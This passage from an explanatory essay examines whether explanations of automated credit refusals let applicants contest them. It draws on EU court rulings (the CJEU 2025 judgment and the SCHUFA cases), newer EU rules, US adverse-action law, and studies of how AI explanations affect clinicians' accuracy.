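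To contest the refusal, she needs facts that she can check or use against the bank. With the figures supposed in earlier sections, the notice might read:

> We recorded your income as adequate, your credit history as short and your area as poor. If your address had been elsewhere, you would have scored 60 and we would have lent to you. Of 20 past borrowers with the same three entries, 11 defaulted. A model that ignored addresses would have approved you, but made two fewer correct decisions per 1,000 past borrowers. We approve 70 percent of black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. You can correct our records, send us other evidence that you will repay, and ask a member of staff to decide again.

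If she only wants a loan later, most of that is beside the point:

> Our records show that your credit history will be long enough in March 2028. If your income is still adequate then, we will lend to you. You do not need to move. We will apply today's rules if you reapply before the end of that year.

The last sentence protects her if the bank retrains its model while she waits.

All three notices are true, but a bank free to choose would probably send the third, which leaves out that her address counted against her. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that a firm could in theory shape an explanation to make people less likely to contest a decision. Huang and Grote add that a single counterfactual explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes, because people can't change most of the inputs that a decision-maker must not use, such as race, sex and age.

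It is also hard to give people every counterfactual they might need to contest a decision. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Changing race and sex one at a time would miss this. With ten forbidden yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

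The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer asked how the company had assessed her. The full judgment (available on BAILII) reports that the company said it had weighted certain data about her equally, and that the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay that amount.

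The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that this means explaining the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" in effect requires a faithful explanation, since a sensible account of some other procedure would not satisfy it.

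An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the customer the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU held instead that the company must explain which of her personal data it used and how, even if its calculations are complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For credit profiles, the national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

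The court reasoned that people must be able to contest these decisions, and that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The first notice above would probably meet this standard, but a printout of every multiplication in a neural network would not, even though it would be perfectly faithful.

If a firm objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, although an Austrian provision had done so.

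### The SCHUFA rulings

German courts have had to decide what this means for SCHUFA, a credit bureau that sends scores to banks, landlords and phone companies. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how, for years, banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the score largely determines whether the person gets a contract. Because of that condition, customers had to prove what had happened inside the bank.

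On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that if the credit agency SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts should presume that the score caused the refusal. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the written judgments name six appeal courts that had asked consumers for too much proof. If the score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret.

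SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. That court must now check whether each score was decisive, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig objects that people now get the deeper explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of a score, so nobody can use the right to examine the system before it does harm.

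SCHUFA's data types include the length of a person's credit history and, in some cases, address data. An explanation that rates each type separately suits a model that adds up points. But in the lending model, the address matters only when the credit history is short, so a faithful explanation has to mention the combination.

### Newer European rules

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is broader, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, the same day a new German provision on scoring took effect. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic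 and risks, give her own view, and have the lender review the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including most that judge creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, possibly until December 2027. An applicant who wants to rely on Article 86 would need to check which date applies to her case.

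### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary says the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

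The commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These two baselines give different answers for the lending model. The lowest-scoring applicant whom the model approves has 60 points and differs from the refused applicant only in his address, so the first comparison attributes the whole gap to her address. In the second comparison, using the same population as the earlier SHAP calculation, her history accounts for 16.25 points and her address for 11.25.

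The bank could list both reasons. But the commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "short credit history; address" might be sufficient notice. She wouldn't learn from it that fixing either problem would have been enough.

The duty remains in force. Congress wrote it into the Act, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can't remove it by withdrawing guidance. In 2022 the bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their model is too complicated to explain. In November 2025 it proposed to stop treating unintended disparate impact as a violation of the Act. That change would make it harder for the refused applicant to challenge the gap in approval rates, but it wouldn't affect her right to reasons.

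### Grounds for overturning a decision

A loan applicant can receive a true explanation and still have no good argument that the bank should reverse its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves this for several common methods, including counterfactual explanations and LIME. The paper calls a decision correct if it follows from the person's true probability of repaying and the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept.

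Suppose the refused applicant learns that the model would approve someone with her income and credit history who lives across town. She thinks two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the bank may have been right to refuse her and should refuse the other person too. She might also be wrong, since small differences can matter. For example, a lender is right to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only one of them is legally an adult. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these explanations can at best reveal that the model makes an error about the applicant or someone similar to her, and most models make some errors.

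They propose three kinds of evidence that would give her a stronger case. The simplest is a mistake in her data. If the bank overlooked an old account and her credit history is actually long, the model itself would give her 70 points. To find such mistakes, she needs to see what the bank recorded and to try the model with corrected values.

She could also offer evidence that the model didn't use, such as ten years of rent paid on time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information, if used as well as possible, never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the bank's model doesn't take rent payments as an input, so she would have to persuade a member of staff that they are enough to change the decision.

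The third kind of evidence comes from the many models that fit the same data about equally well. Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times with different random choices, and 40 of the resulting models approve her while 60 refuse her. If the correct decision is to approve, 60 models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 40 are wrong. Either way, the process gets her case wrong at least 40 percent of the time:

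P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The 40 percent describes the training process, however, and isn't the probability that her refusal was wrong. If she should have been refused, the bank's model was correct, even though 40 others would have approved her. The split still shows that her refusal depended partly on chance, and a bank that knows this has a good reason to look at her case again.

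Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to such evidence. They acknowledge that providing it could be expensive and expose a company's methods, but reply that it may be questionable whether a bank should automate its decisions if it can't afford to support people who contest them.

Their argument deliberately leaves out discrimination, where a counterfactual can be much more useful. If the law forbids an input, the applicant needn't show that the model predicted badly. Huang and Grote think "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough to demand a review, even if race wasn't the main reason and some smaller change would also have reversed the decision. They require the evidence to show only a serious possibility of error, not to prove that the decision must be overturned. The refused applicant's address is a less clear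 case, because she would also have to show that it stands in for race or that the bank shouldn't use it for some other reason.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, to help them find the ones they need. The applicant could then ask about her address even if the bank had mentioned only her credit history.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). According to Günther and colleagues, the paper finds that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts. One reason is that, in a dispute, the bank chooses among methods that often give conflicting explanations, and the applicant usually can't check its choice.

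### Useful information or a full mechanism

One reply to these criticisms is that the law does not require a full account of the mechanism. The CJEU rejected both a bare formula and a complete list of steps, and suggested that it could be enough to say what would have changed the result. The proofs that explanations can be uninformative concern what the person affected can infer about other people's decisions, while the right to an explanation concerns the decision in their own case.

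The reply works well for counterfactuals that the bank has checked by running its model. The lending model and the alternative network, whose hidden unit adds points back, would produce the same three notices. On a very strict reading of "actually applied", the bank would have to tell the applicant which network it used. That seems unnecessary, because knowing this wouldn't help her correct her data, argue her case or get a loan later.

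Explanations that come from an imitation of the model, or from a language model describing its own reasoning, are a less reliable basis for the letter because they can be wrong about which inputs mattered. A letter based on them could break both the European and the American rules, even if it seems helpful. The bank can reduce this risk by running matched applications to test both the inputs the letter names and those it leaves out.

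Usefulness is a fairly high standard, because the CJEU wants the explanation to help people contest decisions. A true counterfactual about credit history does little to help someone whose complaint is about her address. Current methods can meet the duty to inform her if the bank chooses facts that serve her purposes as well as its own, but they can't ensure that it does.

### What explanations do to people who read them

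Supporters of explanations often hope they will help people notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

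Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of help.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance. The study used written cases instead of real patients and tested only one type of explanation. Still, the test was fairly favourable to explanations, because the biases were large and the explanations pointed to parts of the image that shouldn't have mattered.

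Later work suggests that a more specific explanation can make the problem worse. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8 percent with the marked area and 85.3 percent with the similar images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent. The physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a marked area.

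Research from 2026 found that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable AI-assisted court ruling when it is explained. A court might welcome this, since people who understand a fair ruling have less reason to appeal. But people's acceptance of a ruling is not evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they can't see how the ruling was reached.

If the bank described the lending model's hidden unit to the refused applicant and then secretly switched to the alternative network, its letter would become false, but she would be just as willing to accept it. She might even find a faithful letter less acceptable than a selective one, because she may be content to hear that her credit history is short but angry to learn that she would have got the loan if she lived across town.

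A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people challenge wrong decisions. Suppose the bank tries a new letter on 200 people it refused, 100 because of mistakes in its records and 100 correctly. With the old letter, 40 of the first group and 30 of the second would have complained. With the new one, 20 of the first group and 10 of the second do. The bank receives fewer than half as many complaints, but it also finds only half as many of its mistakes.
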